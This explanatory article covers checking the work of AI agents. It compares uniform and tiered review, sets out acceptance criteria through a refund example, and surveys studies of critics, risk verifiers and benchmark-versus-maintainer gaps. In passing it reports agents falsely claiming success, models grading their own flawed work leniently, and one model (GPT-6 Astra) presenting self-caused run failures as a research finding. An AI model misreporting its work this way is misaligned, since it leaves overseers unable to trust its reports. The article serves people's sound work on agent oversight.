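# Checking the open-ended work of AI agents: uniform review and review by risk

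## Why an agent's work is hard to check

An AI agent is an AI system that works on a task over many steps, using tools and responding to their results. While a chatbot answers questions with text, an agent with suitable tools can book a flight, refund a customer, change a company's software or compile a research report, choosing most of the steps itself. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) treats an agent as a language model together with the software that runs it (the harness) and the environment it acts on. The harness determines which tools the model can call and with what permissions, so the same model may do well in one setup and badly in another.

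A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the request to the final result. The trace is the record of that run: the messages, the tool calls, their results and any reasoning the model wrote down. Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, distinguishes the trace from the outcome. For example, a trace may end with the message "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. Errors in an agent's work include ordinary mistakes and overreach, where the agent does more than anyone asked. Defending agents against deliberate attack is a separate subject.

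### Tasks with and without an answer key

Every attempt at 17 × 24 can be checked against the same answer, 408, but two customers with the same complaint about a late delivery may be due different amounts of compensation. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) built a simulated back office for an online retailer in which agents handle such complaints. To pay the right amount, the agent must find the current policy among outdated ones, subtract earlier refunds, leave out promotional orders, apply an annual cap and notice a memo with an innocuous title that shifts the promised delivery dates for a strike period. Overlooking one of these facts changes the answer.

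Facts of this kind make up the runtime context, which is the conditions under which the agent worked, such as file contents, account state, permissions and the policy in force. The interaction history is what the user and the agent said and did earlier that affects what is now correct. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that deletes saved data while cleaning up after a session. The deletion is appropriate unless the user had asked to keep the data.

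Benchmark designers get around the problem by building the test environment themselves. Because they invented the database used in *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, they could list the changes a correct run must make to it for each task. In live use nobody has made such a list, and the person who made the request may not know enough to write one. Even the simulated user in τ-bench sees only the conversation, not the database or the agent's tool calls. A prepared answer key can also be wrong. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task on which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy and got the customer a better result, but failed the test as written.

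In an experiment in *AGIBenchmark*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of a fact that the agent cannot see. They ran agents built on fifteen open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on twelve tasks that required changing a system, such as making a booking. The first time an agent attempted the change, the system returned an ambiguous reply that looked the same whether or not the operation had taken effect. In half of these runs it had. The correct responses are opposite, because repeating a refund that went through pays the customer twice, while failing to repeat one that did not go through leaves the customer unpaid. Agents completed 67 of 180 runs where the operation had taken effect and 14 of 180 where it had not, compared with 70 of 180 when the reply was clear. In 235 of the 310 runs where the ambiguous reply appeared, the agent neither succeeded in looking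 up the true state nor succeeded in retrying. That is roughly what one would expect if most agents carried on as though the operation had worked. Some of the models were weak (three of the fifteen completed none of the benchmark's ordinary tasks), so the gap between the two ambiguous cases is more useful than the completion rates themselves, which are weak evidence about the strongest agents.

Zhu and colleagues also tested how agents handle information that changes mid-task. In 52 of 360 model-task pairs, the model succeeded when it had a fact from the start but failed when the fact arrived later as a correction. In 20 pairs, the reverse happened. Each pair was run only once under each condition, so chance accounts for some of the differences in both directions.

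### Where a check can happen

A person or a program can check an agent's plan, a single action just before it executes, the work in progress, the finished output, or the whole run in a later audit. The checker has different information at each point. Much of what researchers know about how people use these checks comes from *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), a study based on interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, about overseeing coding agents.

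Someone who reads a plan can spot a misunderstood goal or a poor approach while it is still easy to change. Several of the developers put real effort into this stage, drafting plans with the agent and cutting tasks into small pieces. But the details of the work do not exist yet, and as Zhu and Cai point out, a person who approves a plan cannot catch a wrong argument in a later tool call. A plan also does not guarantee that the agent will follow it. One developer described agents that made an important technical decision in one part of a project, then forgot it hours later and made a different one.

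Just before an action executes, the checker can see the exact call, including its amount and recipient, and can still prevent irreversible harm. How much this helps depends on what the approval prompt shows. For an airline booking, *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) recommends pausing before the purchase and showing the exact itinerary, the final price and the travellers affected. A bare "shall I proceed?" gives a person little to judge by. Even a prompt that shows the full action may not show whether it is correct. The right size for a refund, for example, may depend on a document that the agent failed to open thirty steps earlier.

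Watching the work in progress should reveal that, along with loops and gradual drift from the task, but the volume of work makes this hard. The failed runs that Canale and Soulis studied averaged 66 steps, and in longer ones an operator who sees every tool call may miss the one that matters. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents produce intermediate actions faster than people can meaningfully review them. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched. They relied on rough signs, such as an unusually long run, and some found that an agent they had caught going wrong did not return to the task, so they stopped it and started again. They had mostly delegated small tasks, which need less watching than a run of several hours.

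They did most of their checking on the finished output. At that point the checker can compare the result with the request and with the state of the database, but can't see how the agent reached it. *GroundEval* (2026) uses the term "state-invalid correct" for a right answer that rests on evidence the agent should not have used, such as another user's records or a document from after the relevant date. The checker needs the trace to detect this.

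The usual tests can also miss errors. Sun and colleagues made five changes to each of 100 software projects. Every change contradicted the project's documentation, but the project's existing tests still passed. In their example, a scoring program that should require an exact match accepts a similar meaning instead, which changes what the score measures. Agents make such choices without mentioning them, and the evidence for any one choice may be scattered across messages, tool results and files.

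An auditor has the most evidence, including the trace, the outcome, other runs to compare, and often the complaint that followed. But by then it is too late to stop the run. Repairs may also be incomplete, since restoring an old version of a file does not undo an email the agent has already sent.

A model that is good at auditing finished runs may not be as good at checking live ones. Canale and Soulis tested several models on the same 62 failed runs in two ways. In the audit version, they told the model that the run had failed and let it replace one action anywhere in it. In the live version, they showed the model each irreversible action before execution, without telling it how the run would end, and again let it replace one. The score was the increase in the agent's success rate when it continued from the replacement instead of a replay of its original action. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored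 45.2 points in the audit and 30.6 live. For the three other models tested both ways, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, so the gap may be specific to certain models.

### How checking work moves

Agents save labour largely because nobody has to approve every step. Shi and DiFranzo argue that this moves the labour of checking elsewhere. Before a run, someone must decide what the agent may touch and which actions need confirmation. During the run, the system must keep enough evidence for a person to notice trouble and step in. Afterwards, someone must validate the result and repair any damage. If an affected person objects, the organisation also needs a record to examine and a way to hear the complaint. Shi and DiFranzo call this the reduced-supervision paradox, because these arrangements matter more when people supervise less.

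They see two dangers in the move. A short summary can conceal the decisive step, and the system that acted may also supply the explanation, validation and statement of confidence that justify its action. To see how well developers and researchers describe the replacement arrangements, they coded 63 public documents about agents, including 46 research papers. Thirty-seven of the 63 documents clearly described traces or monitoring, 6 clearly described the placement of checkpoints, and 4 clearly described the independence of the person or system validating the work. One person did most of the coding, the sample was hand-picked, and systems may have controls that their public documents omit, so the counts measure only what people write about their systems.

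The interviews fit the argument. Developers planned in detail to have less to review later, and each time an agent fixed a fault, they had to reread the code because the fix might have altered something else. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about software tests in *Position*. When an agent writes both the code and the tests, the developer has the different but no smaller job of checking whether the tests capture what they wanted.

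Yet Wang and colleagues also grant that a well-chosen test encodes a requirement once, so people don't have to verify it repeatedly. Someone can write a test once and run it on a thousand outputs, which reduces the total amount of checking people have to do, provided the requirement is the same for every output. When the right result depends on the runtime context, part of the requirement changes from run to run, and the work of checking that part is harder to eliminate.

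### Uniform and tiered review

Uniform review applies the same check to all outputs or to a sample in which each output is equally likely to be picked. Tiered review checks some outputs more than others, based on possible harm, doubt about correctness, or both. Escalation means sending an output or action to a person or to a stricter tier.

Machines, people or both can carry out either kind of review. A test suite that runs on every code change is uniform review by machine, and a manager who signs off every refund is uniform review by a person. A retailer might instead run automatic checks on all refunds, have a second model read the unusual ones, and send those above a set amount to an employee.

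*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends tiered review because people cannot approve each action once agents carry out long chains of them. It places human decisions at defined points, chosen by the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. This is a recommendation, not a measured result. Tiered review requires someone or something to sort the work, and a bad output in the lightest tier gets very little scrutiny. Uniform review avoids sorting errors but gives a font change as much scrutiny as a bank transfer.

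Comparing them takes two numbers. The miss rate is the share of bad outputs that a check lets through. The false-alarm rate is the share of good outputs that it stops. Suppose an agent produces 100 outputs, of which 20 are bad:

| | Check accepts | Check stops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good outputs | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Bad outputs | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

The check misses 6 of the 20 bad outputs, a miss rate of 30%, and stops 8 of the 80 good ones, a false-alarm rate of 10%. Of the 78 outputs it accepts, 6 are bad, or about 8%. The share of accepted work that is bad depends on the agent as well as on the check. If the agent improves until only 2 outputs in 100 are bad, the same check will stop, on average, about ten good outputs and between one and two bad ones, so a person reviewing the stopped work will find nothing wrong with most of it. False-alarm rates also vary widely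 between checkers. When Canale and Soulis used five models as live supervisors, each model interfered with between 1 and 8 of 25 runs that were heading for success.

### Overconfidence and reviewer load

Overconfidence means judging work more likely to be correct than it is. The agent, a critic or a human reviewer can be overconfident.

An overconfident agent does not ask a question or look up the state of an account when it should, and it reports success. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that an agent was wrong about its own reasons perhaps 10% of the time and sounded very confident when it was wrong. A rule that escalates work when the agent expresses doubt will miss these cases. Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual success, therefore matters for review.

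A critic is a separate model call that checks an agent's work and reports faults. Its approval is weaker evidence than it seems if it shares the agent's blind spots. Zhu and Cai note that copies of one model share training data and so tend to share errors, and that a critic working from the same misleading context as the agent is not an outside verifier. Shi and DiFranzo add that using a different model does not solve this if both models depend on the same incomplete record.

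People make the same error for their own reasons. The developers in the interviews assumed that the agent's plan accurately described what it had done, took passing tests as proof of correct code, skimmed, and trusted the agent most on subjects they knew little about. One had shipped a feature in a programming language that was new to them a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that "they looked legit". Mitchell and colleagues connect such habits to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, and to anchoring, the tendency to be influenced by an answer seen before forming one's own. Both biases can affect a reviewer who reads the agent's summary and the critic's approval before checking the work.

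Reviewer load is the number and difficulty of the checks asked of a person in a given time. It takes up working hours, and past some point it also makes the checks worse. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that review suffers when approval requests are too frequent or come under time pressure. In a test described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the experimenters swapped one permission prompt in each session for a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was arguing for its own automatic alternative, but the decline is consistent with what Mitchell and colleagues report about approval fatigue. They add that people who hand over a task for long enough lose some of the skill they would need to judge it.

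An extra human check can therefore make the checks around it miss a larger share of errors. Uniform and tiered review divide the same limited attention differently. They should be compared on how many errors each lets through because an agent, a critic or a person was too confident, and on how much work each gives reviewers.

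## Writing down what counts as correct for one run

Acceptance criteria are the written conditions that a run's result must meet to be accepted. For open-ended work, they list the rules that apply to every run and where a checker can find the details that vary. For example, a shop may require every return to arrive before a deadline, but the deadline, the arrival date and any exception differ from order to order.

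### A refund that may be right or wrong

Suppose a customer writes to a shop's service agent, "Can you sort out this coat? It doesn't fit." When the agent asks, the customer says they want their $80 back. The shop accepts returns for 30 days after delivery. The coat was delivered on 1 March and arrived back at the shop on 8 April, more than a week late. The agent reports "refund issued".

The refund is correct if a shop employee wrote to the customer on 20 March and extended the deadline to 15 April. Otherwise, it breaks the shop's policy. The refund is also wrong if the order changed during the run. For example, after the agent read the order but before it paid, the customer might have phoned another employee, who exchanged the coat for a larger one. The customer would then have both a coat and the money. The agent's report is the same in all of these cases.

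One can write the criteria by listing what must be true for the report to be right, then which facts would make it wrong. Each item needs a source of evidence and, if the fact can change, a time at which it must hold.

| Criterion | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The customer wanted money back, not an exchange or store credit | The customer's messages |
| The coat came back before the deadline for this order, including any extension | Delivery and return dates, the policy in force at purchase, and all earlier messages from shop staff |
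| At the moment of payment, nobody had already refunded, exchanged or cancelled the order | A reading of the order taken immediately before payment, with its time |
| The shop has paid exactly one refund of $80, to the original card | The payment system's record, not the agent's message |
| The agent stayed within its refund limit and changed nothing else | The tool calls, and the account before and after the run |
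| The customer received a clear message with the correct amount | The message, compared with the payment record |

The deadline takes the most work to check. One message is enough to show that an employee extended it, but showing that nobody did means searching every channel where staff could have promised an extension. The state of the order is easier to look up, but it can change at any moment, even between the agent's last check and the payment. The shop's software can guard against this by refusing the payment if the order has changed since the agent checked it.

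### What each kind of criterion proves

A criterion about the final state describes a database, file or account after the run. The payment record proves that the shop sent $80 to the card, whatever the agent wrote. It does not show whether the shop owed the money, because the record looks the same with or without the extension. A check that looks only for the expected refund will miss any other changes the agent made, so the checker should compare the whole account before and after the run.

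Some benchmarks also check states that a run should pass through before it ends. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), a framework for validating agents in drug development, mentions ToolSandbox, which tests for intermediate and final milestones. For the refund, a milestone might be that the agent searched earlier messages before paying. This would catch an agent that paid the right amount by luck, but it could also fail an agent that learned of the extension in another legitimate way.

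Rules on permitted actions cover what the agent does during the run. Under VITAL, teams should write down the permitted data sources, the prohibited actions and the points at which the agent must escalate to a person. The trace then shows whether the agent complied. An agent can comply and still fail to produce the right result. For example, an agent that does nothing breaks no prohibition. Burugupalli and colleagues give a less obvious example from choosing sites for a clinical trial. One component reads the trial's requirements correctly and another correctly retrieves each site's past enrolment, but the hand-off between them omits the sites' current capacity, so the final ranking is misleading.

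Other criteria require claims to trace to a source. If the agent writes that the deadline was 15 April, a reader should be able to open the message that set it. Finding that message proves that the agent did not invent the date, but the message may concern a different order or come from someone without authority to extend a deadline. Tracing also does not reveal what the agent left out. Microsoft's *Only believe what you can validate* (2026), an opinion article by an employee who helps customers modernise old software, recommends checking in both directions when an agent documents a program. Everything named in the document must exist in the code, and the document must cover all of the code. This check finds inventions and omissions, but the agent may still have misunderstood what a part of the program does.

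Executable tests run the work and compare the outcome with an expected result. The shop could give its refund software a delivery date, a return date and an extension, and check the answer. A pass proves the software behaves correctly for those inputs. The Microsoft article ranks tests of generated code by how much they establish. Successful compilation is the bare minimum, and unit tests (tests of small pieces of code) cover the cases that someone thought to include. Running the new system alongside the old one on live traffic covers everything the system currently handles, but costs far more. Tests can also reject valid solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that tests taken from open-source projects can be too strict because their writers meant to validate one specific change.

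A rubric is a list of qualities for a person or a critic to score, such as whether the message to the customer is clear. It can cover qualities that no program can test. But a good score shows only that the grader found the listed qualities, and a high total can hide a fatal fault, such as paying the wrong person. The freelance marketplace Upwork addressed this in a benchmark of 322 real jobs, described in People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You*. Expert freelancers wrote 5 to 20 acceptance criteria for each job and sorted them into critical, important, optional and pitfall. An agent that failed a critical criterion had not completed the job, however well it did on the others.

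A score that requires everything to be right can differ greatly from an average score. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a test of 91 tasks, of which the leading model, Claude Fable 5, fully solved only 3%. Newer models have since replaced it, but the pattern of errors is useful for writing criteria. Weaker models missed relevant files or produced unusable results. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that they could have found only by combining several sources. The coat's extended deadline is such a detail, so it needs its own line in the criteria.

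Only the user's preference can settle some questions, such as whether a customer wants a refund or a larger coat. On other points, the user's approval is poor evidence that the agent acted correctly. A customer may be happy with a refund that the shop did not owe, and cannot see whether the agent changed someone else's order. Preferences can also change as people watch an agent work.

### How the strength of checks varies by field

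*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, ranks checks in eight tiers. At the top are formal verifiers such as the proof assistant Lean, which accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows. Executable tests and physical experiments come next. The bottom three tiers contain human judgement, weak signals and a model's opinion of the work.

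How strong a check can be depends largely on the field. In mathematics, an agent can submit its proof to Lean. In the search for better algorithms, Google DeepMind's FunSearch runs each program and keeps only those that score well. Chemistry has physical experiments, but someone still has to interpret the measurements. The automated laboratory A-Lab made dozens of inorganic compounds, and later scrutiny focused on whether it had identified them correctly. Systems without an outside check often rely on a model's opinion. The team behind ChemCrow, a 2023 chemistry agent, found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones. Ding and colleagues report that agents that write analyses of data mostly grade their own work.

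Checks in a higher tier are more reliable but often narrower. Lean can confirm that a theorem is true as stated, but a person must judge whether the formal statement expresses what the mathematician meant. The refund needs checks from several tiers. A program can confirm the payment, but if the employee's message of 20 March said only "don't worry, take your time", someone has to decide whether that extended the deadline.

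Strong checks also depend on records. Ding and colleagues examined 24 working research systems and found that 83% had public code, but only 38% had public versions of the traces or random seeds (the starting values for a program's random choices) needed to reproduce a run. These figures cover only what developers published, and their private records may be more complete. In the refund example, a shop would have the same gap if it kept the agent's instructions but not the state of the order at the time of the refund.

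### Passing tests and acceptable work

Software is a good place to measure the difference between passing a check and being acceptable, because many projects have both automated tests and maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 reported issues from 12 open-source projects. For each issue, an agent writes a patch (a proposed code change), and an automated grader tests it.

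METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compared the grader's verdicts with those of maintainers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, 265 of which had passed the grader, and 47 patches by human developers that the projects had already accepted. For each patch, the maintainers decided whether to accept it or request changes, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

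The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human patches. METR therefore treated 68% as the most a model could be expected to achieve, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. The models scored about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the grader after this adjustment, and about 35 points lower without it. After allowing for noise in the maintainers' decisions, METR concludes that they would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. This figure measures how much of the accepted work is bad, which is different from the miss rate.

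Some rejections concerned style or a project's coding standards. In others, the patch had passed the tests but broke another part of the code or did not fix the reported issue. The grader rarely rejected valid work. The maintainers looked at 31 patches that had failed the grader, covering 27 issues, and found valid work for only one issue. So the strictness that OpenAI warns about seems to explain little of the gap in this sample.

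The gap in the study is larger than it would be in practice, because each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers normally revise their patches after review. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The maintainers also worked without their usual automated tools. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about the best agents now. METR found some sign that maintainers' acceptance was improving more slowly than test scores, but the difference largely disappeared when it considered only models that had been the best available at their release. An earlier METR comparison covered 18 tasks and one model, with METR's own staff as reviewers. Its results are not directly comparable because its tasks were much larger, with human solutions averaging more than 500 changed lines, against about 17 in the later study.

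Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has tested more recent models on its own work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Its staff graded the output by hand against the standards they apply to employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the rubric items on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

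In a second report in November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including newer versions of both. None met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In analysing a data centre, two Claude models did reach the level Epoch expects of a contractor. The same work can therefore pass or fail depending on the standard, which is a reason to name it in the criteria. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempts and struggle to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

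When a model scores 65%, a person may still have more than a third of the work left to do, because, as Hong and colleagues point out, models may be meeting the easier items. They add that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these tasks if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of other models' responses so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a finding about the models. Someone who trusted the write-up would have drawn a false conclusion, however many other rubric items it satisfied. A criterion requiring the agent to separate set-up failures from results would have caught this.

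Epoch's trial is small and uses one organisation's standards. Its tasks lean towards work that models cannot yet do. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The results are better evidence that models with high benchmark scores can still produce unacceptable work than of how much office work agents can do.

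### Criteria that are missing or change during the run

Few requests come with complete criteria. Wang and colleagues describe a "clarification spiral" in programming. An agent starts work with wrong assumptions about what the user wants, the user rejects the result and adds an instruction, and the next attempt reveals another misunderstanding.

Recording assumptions makes some of these gaps visible. If the agent writes, "I took the message of 20 March to cover this order", an employee can confirm that in seconds, whereas finding the same assumption in the trace could take much longer. The agent can list only the assumptions it noticed making, so someone or something still has to search for facts it overlooked.

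Asking about every assumption would take up much of the time the agent was meant to save. A sensible rule is to ask when two readings of the request lead to different actions. "Sort out this coat" could mean a refund or an exchange, so the agent was right to ask. If the employee's messages left it unclear whether the new deadline was 10 or 15 April, the agent could note the ambiguity and continue with a coat that came back on 8 April, since it would qualify either way.

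The agent must also ask someone who can answer the question. The customer knows whether they want money or a larger coat, but the shop must decide whether a vague message extended the deadline. It is hard to tell how well agents choose when to ask. Wang and colleagues say that researchers lack open data on conversations between developers and coding agents, and that common benchmark scores don't measure how well the two understood each other.

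Once the criteria are settled, someone should save a dated version before seeing the result. Otherwise it is tempting to adjust the criteria to fit what the agent produced. Ding and colleagues mention a similar problem in research, where a claim may rest on a result chosen afterwards from many attempts.

Even when the criteria are fixed, the facts can change during a run. For example, if the rule is that nobody may have exchanged the coat before payment, that condition is no longer met once an employee exchanges it. Sometimes the rule itself changes, for instance if the shop introduces a new returns policy while the agent is working. The shop then needs a new version of the criteria that records when and why the rule changed and whether the change applies to existing orders. A reviewer can then judge each action by the version in force when the agent took it.

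### When a person's judgement is the standard

For some work, nobody can specify a good result in advance. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test that gave agents the main research questions of two unpublished AI papers. The agents also received thousands of dollars to spend on using AI models. The papers' original authors graded the results as they would a conference submission. They knew the questions well and could recognise a good answer that differed from their own, though they might also have favoured their own approach.

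The Microsoft article takes a stricter view of such reviews. Its author describes showing a customer's experts more than 2,500 words of agent-written documentation about one old program. They read the first 10 to 20 lines and said it looked good. The author recommends having the expert confirm or correct each business rule the agent extracted, one by one, and argues that a check that can't be broken down this way is itself the problem. This approach suits documentation, which consists largely of separate claims, but works less well where quality depends on how the parts fit together. When Epoch asked Fable 5.1 for a graphic and supplied many examples of Epoch's style, the model produced a chart too crowded to communicate effectively. Someone could add a rule against crowding, but applying it would still take a designer's judgment.

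Even when a decision requires judgement, the criteria can specify who makes it, what evidence they must see and what record they must leave. Suppose nobody extended the coat's deadline, but the customer had been in hospital and the shop lets managers make exceptions for hardship. No list of conditions will cover every case that deserves an exception, and two managers may disagree, just as METR's maintainers turned down about a third of the human patches that their projects had once accepted. The criterion for this run could require a manager to see the dates and the customer's explanation, and to approve the exception before the agent pays. A program can check that the approval exists and came before the payment, but the manager decides whether to grant the exception.

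## Automated checks before a person looks

Some automated checks are single rules that need very little computation, while others call a second model to test the agent's work. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends giving each check to the simplest mechanism that can do it. For the returned coat, a rule can compare the refund with the agent's limit, but interpreting an employee's vague message about the deadline needs a model or a person. If the rules run first, the second model only has to check the runs that pass them.

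### Rules and state checks

A schema check confirms that a tool call has the right form, for example that a refund request includes an order number and a positive amount. A fixed rule can also block a refund above the agent's limit or a second refund for the same order, but neither check can determine whether the shop owes the money.

Even a simple rule can catch errors that models miss. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations and applied a rule that compares whether the task called for a change to the database with whether the agent made one. Two people labelled 120 of the conversations and found 11 in which the agent made a change it should have refused. The rule caught all 11. The agent made the wrong decision about a change in 53 of the 120 conversations, and the rule missed 29 of these, mostly cases where an expected change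 had the wrong content or came at the wrong time.

The rule also depends on part of the answer key, because someone must record in advance whether each task calls for a change. Im suggests that companies could record this for each type of request. That works for questions about opening hours, which should never alter an account, but not for refund requests, because only some of them call for a payment.

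Execution and state checks run the agent's software or inspect the files and records it leaves behind. They catch agents that wrongly report success. Jarmak describes a set of 1,750 coding runs in which one model submitted work every time, but only 44% of it passed an external test.

Automated checks can reject good work if they require too specific a result. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) reports an audit of the test scripts in OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. Reviewers found no bad runs among those the scripts had accepted, but among the rejected runs, one annotator found 37 good ones and another found 35. In one case, the agent added a column at position D of a spreadsheet, but the script checked only column C. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists another cause, a stale reference state. For example, a shop might compare a customer's account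 with a copy made before another employee updated it.

### Agents that check their own work

Asking the agent to check its own work takes little extra work, since it already has the context. But models judge an action more leniently when the conversation shows it as their own. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had ten models rate actions twice, once in the conversation that produced them and once in a fresh conversation where the user presented them. For code, they measured how well the ratings separated patches that passed the tests from patches that failed, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.99 in a fresh conversation, 0.92 when the model rated its patch in the next turn, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in one reply. The ratings rose most for incorrect code.

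Simply telling a model that it had written the code had little effect on the bias, and more reasoning did not consistently reduce it. A fresh conversation therefore helps even if the same model does the checking. The bias was much weaker for work by other models or people, so a developer who tests a self-check on someone else's code will overestimate how well it works in practice.

An agent may also recognise a risk and take it anyway. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (August 2025), Tang, Li and colleagues built 328 test cases from simulated runs in which agents had done something risky. For each case, they described the situation in general terms, such as an agent deleting files from a nearly full disk without checking their importance, and asked the model whether the action was risky. They also showed the model the actual trace and asked the same question. Finally,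 they stopped the trace just before the risky action and let the agent continue. Nine models recognised more than 98% of the risks in the descriptions and 60% to 88% in the traces, but acted safely in only 5% to 26% of cases when they continued the run themselves.

Tang and colleagues then added a risk verifier, a separate call to the same model that examined each proposed action before execution. Because models recognised risks best in general descriptions, another call first rewrote the trace as a general description. In one example, the verifier objected to a date range when it read the raw trace, but with the rewritten version it found the main problem, that the agent was about to send sensitive financial data without the user's consent. After each objection, the agent proposed a new action, until the verifier accepted one or reached a limit.

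Across eight models, an average of 14% of continuations were safe without safety guidance, 45% with written guidelines in the agent's prompt, and 69% with the verifier. For most models, helpfulness scores with the verifier were close to those with the written guidelines. In a test with one model, most of the benefit came from the first round of criticism.

The study does not measure false alarms, because every case contained a risk. A model that called everything risky would have scored perfectly on the two recognition tests. The cases also came from runs where agents had already gone wrong, so the low share of safe continuations is not the rate to expect in ordinary work. Another language model judged whether each continuation was safe. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current agents. The improvement from a separate check is more informative,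 because the agent and the verifier were the same model.

### How a critic reviews a run

A critic starts without the agent's conversation. In October 2026, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, published the full instructions for a critic of coding work. Its procedure is:

1. The critic receives the task and the agent's changes to the files. In some versions it also receives the trace.
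2. It lists the task's requirements and gives each a weight from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (core). One core item must cover the point on which a solution that looks right could still be wrong.
3. It tests each requirement by running the work as a user would, in the agent's workspace. It can write temporary tests in a separate folder but must not change the work itself.
4. It marks a requirement as met only if a test that it ran shows this. If it cannot run the decisive test, it reports the requirement as unverified.
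5. It returns a verdict, the evidence for each requirement and an explanation of any faults. The harness sends objections to the agent, which revises its work.

In the standard version, the loop stops when the critic approves the work or when the agent resubmits it after one objection, without another check. In versions with more rounds, the critic sees its earlier checklist but has to work out the requirements again, repeat the tests that failed and make sure the repair has not broken anything else. A run can also hit its time limit before the loop finishes. In one case, the critic correctly found that a program did not finish cleaning up after a cancelled task, but the 45 minutes ran out before the agent had repaired it.

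The checklist needs as much care as the tests. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, found that a model that writes and scores a checklist in one step tends to choose criteria that fit what the agent did, so they have the model write the checklist from the task alone, before it sees the run. They also found that models added requirements that were not in the task, and so rejected good work.

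A critic that checks a customer-service agent needs evidence from the conversation and the company's records. *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for regulated customer service, requires each of the critic's findings to point to an event in the trace, and any failed finding fails the critic's part of the check. In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026), the critic also receives a rule-based checker's record of tool use, where available, and flags any action that the agent claimed without a successful tool call. This critic must judge the agent only on information the agent could see, which is fair for grading the agent but could excuse a refused refund if the agent never opened the message that extended the deadline. To protect the customer, a critic needs to search the shop's records itself.

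### Gains and costs of extra checking

Zhang and colleagues compared 17 ways of adding checks to seven coding models. They used 31 tasks from Terminal-Bench, which tests work on the command line, and about 30 from SWE-bench Verified, with three attempts at each task. Without extra checking, the models solved an average of 55.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 70.9% of the SWE-bench tasks. For 18 visual and interactive tasks, such as games and 3D scenes, people compared results produced with and without a check, not knowing which was which.

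The designs fall into four groups: initial instructions, reminders, completion gates and independent review. The initial instructions were to run the work before finishing, and the reminders repeated this during the run. When the agent tried to finish, a completion gate sent it either a request for another check or a message that the task was incomplete, whether or not that was true. In independent review, a cheaper model critiqued the work.

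| Check | Terminal-Bench gain (points) | Cost | SWE-bench gain (points) | Cost | Visual tasks (net preference, points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial instructions (2 designs) | 1.2 to 3.3 | 1.03–1.08× | −1.1 to 3.9 | 0.93–0.94× | −3.2 |
| Reminders (3) | 3.5 to 5.4 | 0.90–1.12× | −0.3 to 3.6 | 0.85–0.89× | −3.2 |
| Completion gates (8) | 0.7 to 6.0 | 1.60–1.76× for false rejections | −0.5 to 6.2 | 1.48–1.56× for false rejections | 2.7 |
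| Independent review (4) | 5.9 to 9.5 | 1.13–1.25× | 3.9 to 6.6 | 1.00–1.04× | 13.2 to 23.8 |

Costs are relative to a run without extra checking and include the critic and any revisions. Instructions and reminders sometimes reduced cost because agents produced less output. Telling an agent that its work was incomplete was expensive because the message did not specify the problem. Depending on the model, agents took a median of 12 to 19 more steps after one version of this message and changed files in 86% to 96% of runs.

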